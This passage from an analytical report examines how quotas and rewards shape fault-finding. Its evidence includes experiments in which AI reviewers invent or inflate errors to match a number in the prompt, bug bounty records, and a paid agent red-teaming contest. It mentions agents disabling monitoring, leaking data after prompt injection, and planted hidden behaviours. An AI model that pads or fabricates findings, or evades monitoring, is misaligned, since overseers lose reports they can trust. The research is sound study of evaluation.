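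Evaluators who read long records of a model's actions could make both mistakes. Suppose that, in one session, an assistant gives a wrong drug dose and later switches off its monitoring software. A reviewer who has read hundreds of harmless sessions might record the wrong dose, skim the rest and miss the second failure. This could happen under a flat fee. A quota might make it worse, because the wrong dose already counts as a finding and the reviewer needs to move on to the next one. The search experiments did not test whether quotas have this effect.

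These findings apply less well to the earlier stages of red-teaming, when evaluators decide what situations to create. People in the search experiments looked at images that someone else had made. The rarity of failures can explain why an evaluator misses one in the records, but not why an evaluator decides to skip a difficult test, such as the server test.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments gave AI safety evaluators a minimum number of failures to find. Some question-writing projects came close by accepting only questions that fooled the model. Bartolo and colleagues, who paid a bonus instead, found that trying to fool the model added only about four seconds to the median time per question. They noted that the difference had been larger in earlier work with the stricter rule. That fits the idea that requiring people to succeed changes how they work, but the projects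 used different models and nobody randomly assigned the two rules.

An experiment that randomly assigned evaluators to a quota or a flat fee would also have to vary how rare the severe failures were. If both groups missed the rare ones equally often, the quota would not be the cause.

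## Experiments on AI systems asked to find faults

AI systems that review other people's work often report faults that do not exist. Some also adjust how many faults they report to match a number in the prompt. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they told an AI evaluator to find at least N failures and varied N, although such an experiment would be cheap to run.

AI systems already do much of the testing. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated. Because an AI evaluator's target is often just a sentence in its prompt, researchers can change only that sentence and run the test a thousand times.

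### Targets already written into prompts

At least one AI reviewer has worked under an explicit quota. In *BMAD code-review workflow needs findings validation step*, the user alexeyv quoted an instruction from BMad Method, a set of ready-made workflows for AI coding assistants: "Find 3-10 specific issues in every review minimum". A reviewer that reports fewer than three gets a message that it is not looking hard enough and must find at least three more, so one that found two would need five in total. The user complained that this encourages padding and that no later step checks whether the findings matter. The project's own documentation, *Adversarial Review*, warns that an AI told to find problems will find them "even when they don't exist", and leaves people to filter the results.

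That workflow reviews ordinary software, but prompts for AI safety work can contain targets too. *AuditBench* (2026) tests how well AI auditors can uncover hidden behaviours that researchers have trained into a model. One of its prompts contains the words "There IS a planted quirk" and gives the auditor the job of finding it, which amounts to a quota of one. This does little harm in a test where the quirk exists, but in a real evaluation nobody knows beforehand whether there is anything to find.

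A prompt in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) asks for every flaw in a piece of web software but adds that it is okay to find none.

### What a number in the prompt does

The closest test of a numeric target involved finding grammar errors. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 short passages by English learners, each with three to seven known errors. Yang used one prompt to ask whether the passage had any errors, and others to tell the models it had "exactly" a certain number, which was correct, two too high or two too low. The table shows how far the average reported count was from the true count.

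| Model | No number given | Told two too many | Told two too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | +2.0 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +1.9 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The GPT and Claude models largely reported as many errors as the prompt specified, while the number hardly affected the Gemini models. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it reported the same error and five false ones, including spaces before punctuation that were not in the text, and still missed the other three real errors.

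Even an inflated error count in the prompt reduced GPT-5.4's false alarms, because the model reported about seven errors too many when given no count. Yang also scored each list against the real errors, penalizing false alarms more than missed errors. All six models scored highest when the prompt understated the number of errors by two.

A model told "This passage has exactly six errors" may simply believe it, so Yang's experiment cannot separate belief from obedience to a demand such as "find at least six." The experiment also did not score the severity of errors, so it shows padding but could not show diversion from serious errors to minor ones.

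Asking for more findings can have a similar effect even without a number. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. In one version, the model reviewed each piece once. In another, a fresh session then received questions and answers about the piece and was told to find new errors.

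| Average per piece | One review | Two reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Repeats of errors already found | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| False findings | 5.2 | 8.5 |
| Total findings | 9.3 | 15.2 |

The second review added about six findings per piece, but fewer than one in ten was a new planted error. In half of the pieces, it found no new real errors. Song attributes this to pressure on the model to produce findings after the easy errors had run out, but a second review also gives a model twice as many chances to make mistakes. Song did not test a second review in which the model was told it could report nothing, which would have separated these explanations.

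### Rejecting correct work

An AI reviewer can also pad a report unintentionally, by mistaking correct work for faulty work. Jin and Chen studied this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026). They gave five models more than 1,400 short programs, half labelled correct and half buggy, and asked whether each one met its written requirements. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix whenever the answer was no.

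The models often rejected programs labelled correct, and most did so more often when they also had to explain their verdict and fix the code. On one set of 164 tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict and 73% when it also had to explain and fix. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for 4,190 false rejections. Almost half were broad claims that the program's logic was wrong, often with no checkable example, and another 14% relied on requirements the models had made up.

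None of these prompts required a rejection. Jin and Chen suggest that asking for a repair biases models towards finding something to repair. A quota would add a direct demand for faults on top of any such bias.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study in November 2026 with six newer models and found a coding error in the original. For the largest of the three sets of programs, the released code defined the tests but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 labelled buggy. When Farrag ran the tests, 26 of the 533 entries labelled correct failed. Those 533 entries covered only 91 different tasks, so one mislabelled program could count against a reviewer several times.

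Farrag removed programs with doubtful labels and added Java versions of some tasks. On this audited set, asking for an explanation and a fix raised false rejections by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7). Farrag then compared disputed programs with their written requirements and found that 79 supposedly correct ones were defective, so many of the rejections counted as false had been right.

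| False rejections | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, average of five models | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Replication, original programs and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Replication, audited programs | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Replication, after checks against the requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same programs and scoring, so the coding error cannot explain the large drop between them. Newer models are a likely reason, though Farrag also changed other settings. The last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag mainly checked programs that a model had rejected and could have missed defects in programs that every model accepted.

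The remaining effect is small. Farrag estimates that if 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, asking for an explanation and a fix would add about two false rejections per 100 programs and produce about nine fixes that pass the tests. Stronger models were less affected. On the audited programs, the prompt raised false rejections by 7.8 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

The same bias towards rejection appears in hardware design. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of chip designs, one correct and one faulty in each pair, and used simulations to confirm which was which. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. GPT-5.4 missed 3.5% of the faulty designs and rejected 29% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 10 in 100 designs were faulty, it would flag about 36,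 and about 26 of those would be correct.

Under a quota, a reviewer like this would have plenty of false findings to report, even without any intent to deceive. The best models did much better. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only 2% of the correct designs. Some weaker models improved when they had to give a reason before their verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy, for example, rose from 70% to 86%.

A model can correctly flag a design as faulty for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but identified the actual defect in only 41%, so counting its flags would overstate how many defects it found.

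### The flaw that more than 80 agents endorsed

Clients who have several AI reviewers check each other may still receive false findings. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) describes using more than 80 AI agents to look for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The agents wrongly reported that an attacker could gradually work out protected information by sending altered messages and comparing the software's responses. According to Agarwal, all of the agents endorsed the finding. Ten were specifically assigned to review it, so ten is the safer figure for how many examined it closely.

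A separate AI session compiled OpenSSL, ran three test cases and found that the flaw did not exist. The attack depended on two kinds of wrong key producing different responses, but the responses were identical. The agents had all made the same incorrect assumption about how the software handled altered messages, so their agreement added almost no evidence.

Agents can also agree to reject a real flaw. In another of Agarwal's projects, they unanimously dismissed a flaw in an image-colour library because triggering it seemed to need a 174-megabyte file. Agarwal had another agent look for a smaller file that would trigger it, and that agent found one of 4.8 kilobytes. The flaw later received an official vulnerability number. These are isolated cases from one person's work, so they cannot show how often unanimous agents are wrong.

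The OpenSSL case supports checking reported AI failures by rerunning the test rather than asking another model to read the report. Rerunning works well for checking whether a model gave a wrong drug dose, but less well for checking whether it did so to deceive the user, because repeating the prompt reproduces the answer without showing the motive.

AI assistance can be worthwhile even when it produces more false findings. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared security testers who could use AI with others who could not. Those with AI submitted 411 candidate findings, against 139 from those without. Experts excluded about a quarter of the AI-assisted findings as unsupported, repeated or otherwise invalid, leaving about 306. But the experts had about three times as many reports to check, and some bug bounty programmes have also received large numbers of AI-written reports. An AI evaluator can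 write an extra finding in seconds, so it can easily meet a quota with findings that the client may need a lot of time to verify.

### How instructions change red-teaming results

The experiments so far mostly concern grammar and code, but Feffer and colleagues studied red-teaming. From the 228 exercises and methods, they identified 13 ways that practice varies, including the length of the instructions, the expertise of the red-teamers and the time available. They then took instructions from five real exercises and had a model rewrite them for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail, which produced 45 instruction sets.

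An AI red-teamer made 100 attempts with each set against each of five models, or 22,500 in total. Another model judged the responses, of which 20,812 were usable. The table shows how often the attempts succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
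| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

To produce 20 failures, the red-teamer would have needed about 92 attempts if its instructions included examples and about 139 if they didn't. The odds of success typically differed by a factor of 1.24 between kinds of harm and 1.31 between models, so the choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Anyone comparing two red-teaming reports therefore needs to see the instructions used in each.

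The table's evidence is stronger for specificity than for length, examples or definitions. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied how specific the instructions were, but the other three features came with the five original documents and were not varied independently. Something else about the documents that contained examples could therefore explain their higher success rate. The main patterns appeared again when the researchers used a more capable model as the red-teamer.

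Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, instructions about physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, while instructions that named one severe harm, help with making a deadly poison, succeeded 5.3% of the time. Finding twenty failures would take about 144 attempts with the broad instructions and 377 with the specific ones. A quota would therefore give an evaluator a strong reason to keep the instructions broad, even if the client cared most about the poison. For psychological harm, however, very specific instructions worked best.

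Incentives are among the 13 features. They range from fixed pay and prize money to appeals to help AI safety, and for AI agents they include reward signals and orders to comply. Feffer and colleagues recorded these incentives but did not vary them in their experiment. They asked the red-teamer to write 20 prompts at a time, which set a quota for prompts written rather than failures found.

### An experiment on "find at least N"

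A direct test would give AI evaluators the same material but different minimum numbers of failures to report. The material could be packets of records of an AI assistant at work. Some packets should contain no planted failures, and the others could contain eight each. Six of the eight would be minor and easy to see, such as a wrong date in an email. Two would be severe and harder to find, such as the assistant switching off monitoring software in one session and giving a false explanation in another.

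| Instruction | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Report any failures; it is fine to find none | The baseline |
| Report any failures | Whether permission to find none matters |
| Report at least 4 | Whether the evaluator stops after the easy failures |
| Report at least 8 | Whether a minimum equal to the planted number helps |
| Report at least 16 | Whether the evaluator splits or invents failures |

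Every evaluator should have the same limited computing budget. Without a limit, an evaluator could find all the minor failures and still look for severe ones, so the experiment could not show whether a quota diverts effort from severe failures to minor ones. Researchers should also use models from several developers, since the GPT and Claude models in Yang's study reacted so differently from the Gemini models.

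The experiment needs separate scores for severe failures, minor failures, repeats and false findings. A single accuracy score could hide a shift from severe failures to minor ones, because an evaluator that found two minor failures instead of one severe failure would appear to improve. Separate scores would also show whether a higher minimum made the evaluator look harder and find more severe failures, as it might.

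Evaluators should not grade the severity of their own findings. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models that reviewed another model's work labelled 70% of their correct findings "major" or "critical", but also 55% of their false ones. Nobody checked the false findings by hand, so some may have been real. *K2-Horizon* (2026) had 11 models review mathematical papers with 717 known issues. The models gave exactly the right severity and classification to only 41% to 56% of the issues they found, depending on the model.

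Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. On 42 chip designs that Mahmud tested with both real and artificial faults, the models missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. The packets should therefore include some failures that arose naturally. They will probably also contain real failures that nobody put there, as Farrag's programs did. People who do not know which instruction an evaluator received should check every unexpected finding and search a random sample of the other records just as carefully.

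Earlier work suggests that AI reviewers would miss some faults even without a quota. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes planted in research papers. If evaluators found 60% of severe failures without a quota and 50% with one, researchers would need about 390 severe failures per instruction for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With two severe failures per packet, they would need about 195 packets, or somewhat more because failures in the same packet are not independent. Using the same packets for every instruction would make the comparison more precise.

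This design tests how evaluators read existing records. A second version could test how they choose what to look for, which is where the evaluator in the earlier server example went wrong. Researchers could train several minor faults and one rare, severe fault into a model, as *AuditBench* does with its hidden behaviours, and let AI red-teamers decide how to use a fixed number of attempts. They could then check the logs to see whether a higher minimum made the red-teamers give up sooner on the severe fault.

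## What bug bounty records show

Bug bounties provide the best field evidence of how people who search for faults respond to the size of the reward. After Google roughly tripled its top reward in 2024, hunters found more flaws in its most sensitive systems and fewer in its ordinary ones. Since then, AI tools have made reports so easy to write that several programmes have stopped paying for them.

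### From report to payment

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google handles a bounty hunter's report of a suspected flaw in its software. A security engineer triages the report by checking whether the flaw is real, reproducing it and judging how much harm it could do. Most reports never lead to a bug, but if the engineer accepts one, the team responsible for the product gets a bug to fix, and a panel decides on a reward, usually within two or three weeks.

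Google also counts several reports as a single bug when they stem from one underlying problem, so a hunter gains little by describing the same flaw in four ways. Under this rule, the evaluator in the earlier example, who listed one wrong drug dose as four findings, would probably get credit for only one.

Google's bug bounty rewards depend on the type of flaw and how sensitive the affected system is. Google publishes the maximum for each combination. Reviewers then adjust the payment for the quality of the report and how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. In 2023, Google paid 632 people from 68 countries.

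### Google's 2024 reward increase

Google had barely changed the rewards in its main programme since 2013 when it raised them in July 2024. These are some of the maximums it published before and after:

| What the flaw lets an attacker do | Most sensitive applications | Ordinary Google applications | Low-priority applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run code on Google's servers | $31,337 → $101,010 | $31,337 → $75,000 | $1,337–$5,000, unchanged |
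| Read files or databases freely | $13,337 → $75,000 | $13,337 → $50,000 | $1,337–$5,000, unchanged |
| Run code on a victim's device | $7,500 → $20,000 | $3,134 → $10,000 | $100 → $200 |

Wang and colleagues describe rewards in the lowest tier as unchanged, although the published tables show a few small rises there too.

The study covered 957 bugs that 487 people reported in 2023 and 2024, and compared the 18 months before the reward increase with the six months after it. It excluded bugs from special events and grants. Its main analysis stops at the end of 2024 because in 2025 other companies raised their rewards and many hunters began using AI tools.

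To measure how strongly hunters responded, they calculated an *elasticity*, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means doubling the payment doubles the number of bugs. They calculated it for all bugs and for three kinds of valuable bug. Tier 0 bugs affect Google's most sensitive systems or have global impact. High-severity bugs allow especially harmful attacks, whatever the target. High-merit bugs come with reports of exceptional quality.

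| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Change in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about +124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.67 | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |

The approximate figures for Tier 0 follow from the study's other results.

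The total rose by 37%, but there is no firm evidence that the new rewards caused this. Wang and colleagues fitted one trend line to the months before the increase in rewards and another to the months after it, then measured the gap between the lines in July 2024. A gradual change in the market should not produce a sudden gap, so a large one would point to the rewards. For all bugs, the gap was about 10 a month, with a 95% interval from −8 to 28, which includes zero. When the researchers excluded bugs in Google's cloud products, which got a separate programme in October 2024, the total no longer rose, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs still did.

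The evidence for Tier 0 bugs is stronger, with a statistically significant gap of 2.3 a month. But the counts are small, which is why the interval for the elasticity is so wide. The study's figures imply about six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after. The gap for high-merit bugs narrowly missed significance on the same test, and some of their rise may come from hunters writing better reports of flaws they would have found anyway.

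Higher payments had a much smaller effect on the number of high-severity bugs, which rose by only 55% even though the average payment for them more than tripled. The study is therefore better evidence that money draws hunters to sensitive targets than that it makes them find more dangerous attacks.

The elasticities also depend on average payments, which can change with the mix of bugs even if the published rewards stay the same. The average payment rose by 76% in two Google programmes that did not raise their rewards.

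#### Where the extra effort came from

Some of the effort seems to have come from the middle of the range. Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications, fell from about 29% of bugs to 14%, and from roughly ten bugs a month to seven. The share of medium-severity bugs also fell, though less clearly. At the bottom of the range, Tier 3's share rose slightly, which could be chance, and low-severity bugs rose from about 2% of the total to 5%.

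Changes in relative rewards explain only part of this pattern. Google used to pay the same for a flaw that let an attacker run code on its servers whether the application was ordinary (Tier 2) or highly sensitive. It now pays about a third more if the application is highly sensitive, which gives hunters a reason to leave Tier 2. But for flaws that run code on a victim's device, rewards rose faster for ordinary applications than for sensitive ones. Rewards for low-priority applications fell furthest behind, yet hunters did not abandon those applications.

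Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the last point. They distinguish professional hunters, who treat bounties as an important source of income, from people who come across a bug while using a Google product. The second group reports what it happens to find, so higher prices elsewhere don't change its behaviour much. The new price list may also have changed how reviewers sorted bugs, since it added "global impact" to the definition of the top category. That could have moved some bugs up a tier without anyone searching differently.

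Individual hunters' records are consistent with skilled people changing what they looked for. People who had taken part before July 2024 found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs afterwards. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them was much more productive than earlier newcomers had been. Higher pay may have attracted better hunters from other companies' programmes or made similar people work harder, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

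#### The comparison programmes and their limits

Wang and colleagues compared the main programme with the two whose rewards stayed the same, one for abuse of Google's services and one for its open-source software. In total, 199 people reported 367 bugs to these two programmes. The monthly total rose by 11%, and no kind of bug became significantly more or less common. Few hunters moved between the programmes. A general rise in bug hunting is therefore unlikely to explain the jump in Tier 0 bugs, though the two programmes are a weak control group because they cover different software.

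Six months is also a short time to study flaws that can take months to find. The supply of bugs changes as Google releases new software, and the researchers could not rule out changes in what rival programmes or black-market buyers were offering. In late 2025, Tier 0 and high-merit bugs became less common again, perhaps because hunters had already found the easier ones. If so, a quota based on the results from late 2024 would have been too high a year later.

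The Google study supports the mechanism behind diversion, because skilled searchers seem to move towards the faults that pay more. As the 100-hour example showed, deep search is worthwhile only if severe findings pay far more than minor ones, so a quota that counts every finding equally should push skilled searchers towards minor ones. However, nobody in the study faced a minimum, and Google mainly raised rewards for hard bugs, so the study does not show anyone moving from hard bugs to easy ones. It also provides no evidence about padding, because it counted only bugs that had survived triage.

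### When reports became cheap to write

The time it took to write a bug report used to discourage bounty hunters from submitting weak ones. Suppose a report takes a day of work worth $300 and earns $500 if the company accepts it. The hunter needs a 60% chance of acceptance to break even. If an AI system can write the report for $1, a chance of one in 500 is enough. The company must still check whether each report is true. For curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, this took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved several of the security team's seven members, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025).

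curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, as its founder Daniel Stenberg wrote in *The pressure*. Its bounty began in 2019 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for which hunters received more than $100,000. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. In 2025, the share fell below 5%, and the project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026. A notice that TechRadar quoted in *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* said bounties give people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

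In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated in July 2025 that about 20% of the year's reports were obvious AI output, about 5% were genuine, and the rest were neither. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the people who submitted the rest in ways that were harder to see, and also complained of people who twisted whatever they found into a critical flaw.

Bounty money probably contributed to the rise in reports to curl, but it can't fully explain it. HackerOne, which hosted curl's programme, compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. The number of reports to those projects stayed flat or fell slightly, while the number to curl rose sharply.

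It is also hard to interpret what happened after curl stopped paying rewards, because at the same time the project moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It returned to HackerOne a month later, still without rewards.

| Period | Reward | Where people reported | What arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | More than twice as many reports as in earlier years, under 5% genuine |
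| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Far fewer reports |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About twice the 2025 rate, 15–16% genuine |

The last row, from Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), shows that people will send large numbers of reports without pay, especially when AI does most of the work. Ending the bounty may have helped improve report quality, since people who made up flaws for money had no reason to continue. But AI tools also got much better during those months, and Stenberg reported that nearly all the good reports were AI-assisted too. Without a similar project that kept paying, there is no way to tell how much each change mattered.

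#### Real flaws that hardly matter

Invented reports had practically disappeared between the spring and October 2026, according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), but the curl project was now receiving too many accurate reports of trivial problems to handle. AI systems tried strange combinations of curl's many options, including ones no real application would use, until something unexpected happened.

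The project responded by asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that more volunteers could help, and only the more serious ones privately. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) considered it unlikely that someone would publish a dangerous flaw by mistake, because reporters almost never understate a problem. More than 90% of submissions over the previous few years were below high severity. The project could not ignore minor flaws, because reporters can appeal if curl refuses to register a real vulnerability in the public catalogue of security flaws.

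A case from November shows that this can happen without any bounty. Anthropic runs a service that scans important open-source software with AI, and curl's maintainers signed up for it. The first email announced 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported how the team classified them:

| Classification | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
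| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Forty-one of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, but the scanner classified far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. The team had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it might have confirmed more of the reported vulnerabilities a few months earlier.

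If a contract had required 40 vulnerabilities, this report would have appeared to meet the quota, but a client who checked the findings would have accepted only five. The scanner had no known quota, so a client who receives an inflated report can't conclude that a quota caused the inflation.

A report full of minor findings is also ambiguous. As of May 2026, every vulnerability that people had found in curl over the previous few years was of low or medium severity, and the last high-severity one dated from October 2023. Hunters may have neglected severe flaws because minor ones were easier to find, or curl may have had very few severe flaws left. Bounty records can't show which explanation is right because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find, a problem that planting known failures would help address.

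### How programmes changed what they pay for

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for curl's rewards for years, paused payouts in March 2026. A group of software companies had funded the program since 2012. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, it had awarded more than $1.5 million, with 80% of payouts going to people who found flaws and 20% to efforts to fix them. HackerOne, which ran it, said AI had expanded discovery and upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them.

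That complaint differs from curl's in 2025. A programme that receives false reports needs a better filter, but if it receives more true reports than it can act on, it is paying for the wrong thing. Agarwal describes the pause as a problem of triage, so false reports and an excess of true ones may both have played a part. The pause also ended rewards at Node.js, a volunteer project with no money of its own to fund them.

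An AI developer could have the same problem, because a quota sets the number of findings without regard to how many the developer can use. If its safety team can fix 20 failures a month and its evaluators must deliver 200, most findings will wait in a queue, and someone will have to sort through them to find the serious ones.

Other programmes stopped for reasons closer to curl's. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reported that submissions to Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and that most were false or low quality. The software company Nextcloud paused its programme in April. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Google suspended most of its open-source programme in October, until 2027, after a surge of automated submissions that were mostly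 invalid. Google's programme was one of the two comparison programmes in the 2024 study, so researchers could not repeat that design today.

Google's experience seems to contradict Stenberg's remark that invented reports had nearly vanished. One possible reason is that Google was still paying up to $31,337 per report, while curl was paying nothing. But Google may also have rejected many reports for being out of scope or too minor, which are common reasons for calling a submission invalid.

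Programmes that still pay have mostly tried to reward quality over volume. In July 2026, GitHub cut its public rewards by at least half at every severity level. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), GitHub now pays $10,000 for a critical flaw in its public programme and at least $30,000 in an invitation-only tier. The public programme previously paid $20,000 to $30,000 or more. The company said "You don't earn more by submitting more" and told hunters that one well-researched finding was worth more than ten speculative ones.

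GitHub's change mainly favours people with a good record. It cut rewards for every severity, so it did not clearly make severe flaws more attractive than minor ones to a newcomer. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* reported that Google raised its top rewards for Android flaws that AI has trouble finding and lowered its standard rewards for Chrome flaws. Google's change is closer to the 2024 increase than GitHub's is, because it widens the gap between rewards for hard and easy findings.

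A programme could also charge a small deposit for each submission and refund it if the report is honest. This would replace some of the deterrent that was lost when AI made reports easier to write. Stenberg considered an entry fee for curl but preferred to drop the bounty, because international payments and disputed charges would create more work and a fee would turn away some people with real findings.

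Hunters can also filter their own reports. In the project where AI agents wrongly endorsed a flaw in OpenSSL, Agarwal had other agents try to disprove each candidate before reporting it. The agents discarded about 79% of some 171 candidates and lowered the severity score in eight of the nine cases where Agarwal measured the change. A hunter who loses nothing when a report is rejected has little reason to filter this way, and an evaluator just short of a quota may avoid it because discarding candidates lowers the count.

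### Bounties for failures of AI models

AI companies run bounties too, but many of these pay for flaws in ordinary software. OpenAI's programme covers security vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company raised its rewards in November 2026. For findings of medium severity or above, the middle of the reward range rose more than fourfold on average. A critical flaw in a core product can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses.

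Part of the bonus depends on the quality of the report. OpenAI wants a reliable demonstration of the flaw, which helps its engineers isolate the problem and makes invented findings easier to reject. A five-level loyalty scheme gives larger bonuses to hunters at higher levels. The scheme would partly reward volume, as a count metric does, if hunters move up by the number of accepted findings, but it would strengthen the incentive to look for serious flaws if they move up by severity. The increase is too recent to show any results.

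*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed extending this approach to the behaviour of AI models. It recommended that developers accept standardised reports of a wide range of flaws from outsiders and promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith. It also called for a way to share reports between companies, because a flaw in one model often affects others. The proposal draws more on how bug bounties are structured than on what they pay, and much of it would work without any payment.

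The main objection is that model failures are harder to define, deduplicate and fix than software bugs. OpenAI left model safety problems out of its first bounty in 2023, saying they are not separate bugs that a developer can fix directly. This difference matters at each step of Google's process.

Triage is the first difficulty. An engineer can usually test whether a software flaw lets an attacker run code on a server. When a model fails only some of the time, the company has to decide how often a failure must occur to qualify, and whether a dangerous answer would have helped someone do harm. A bounty can set the required rate in advance, for example by paying only if the failure occurs in at least five of ten attempts, but that would exclude rare failures with terrible consequences.

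Deduplication may be even harder. Duplicate reports of a software bug often trace back to one mistake in the code. A model rarely has an equivalent, so the developer may not know whether two successful prompts exploit the same weakness. Paying for both lets hunters earn money by rewording successful prompts, but paying only for the first may discourage someone who has found a separate weakness.

A company that fixes a software bug can rerun the attack to check that it fails. Developers can retrain a model to refuse a particular request, but a slightly different wording may still work. Bounty hunters could then report one variant after another, and the developer would keep paying without knowing whether the model had become much safer.

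These differences are real, but software bounties involve more disagreement than the objection suggests. According to curl's records, its maintainers regularly disagree with reporters about whether something is a vulnerability and how severe it is, and they recently changed their own standard. Some model failures are also quite easy to define and check. If an assistant that can run a company's servers sends private files to a stranger after reading a malicious web page, the developer can see from the logs that it happened and how much harm it could have done.

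A bounty can avoid some of the difficulty by paying only for a specified severe result. Prizes for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests, work this way. Hunters then have no financial reason to collect minor failures. But the developer has to know beforehand which failures it fears most, and the prize gives hunters little reason to report a severe failure that nobody thought to describe.

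## Red-teaming contests and tests that admit only failures

Public red-teaming contests are the closest known examples in AI evaluation of paying people by the number of failures they find. They have produced tens of thousands of real failures, but many of these can come from a single idea. Some AI tests keep only the questions that models get wrong. This tends to fill a test with faulty questions, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong.

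### A contest that paid by the count

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants tried to make AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, break their own rules. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. For example, participants had to get an agent working as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records, and a pharmaceutical sales agent to sell insulin at ten times the legal price.

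The rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divided $171,800 in prizes as follows. A "break" is a successful attack.

| Prize | Total | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | People with the most breaks in a stage of the contest or overall |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Everyone with enough breaks, in proportion to their number |
| First to finish | $25,800 | $300 for the first person to break a given model in every scenario of a stage |
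| Wrongful refusals | $10,000 | $500 each for the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models refused |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 new users to achieve a break |

About three-quarters of the prize money depended directly on the number of breaks, and none of it depended on severity, so the stolen medical record and the overpriced insulin earned the same amount. Speed decided ties, which gave people another reason to avoid slow, difficult attacks. The ten people with the most breaks could also get fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the institute.

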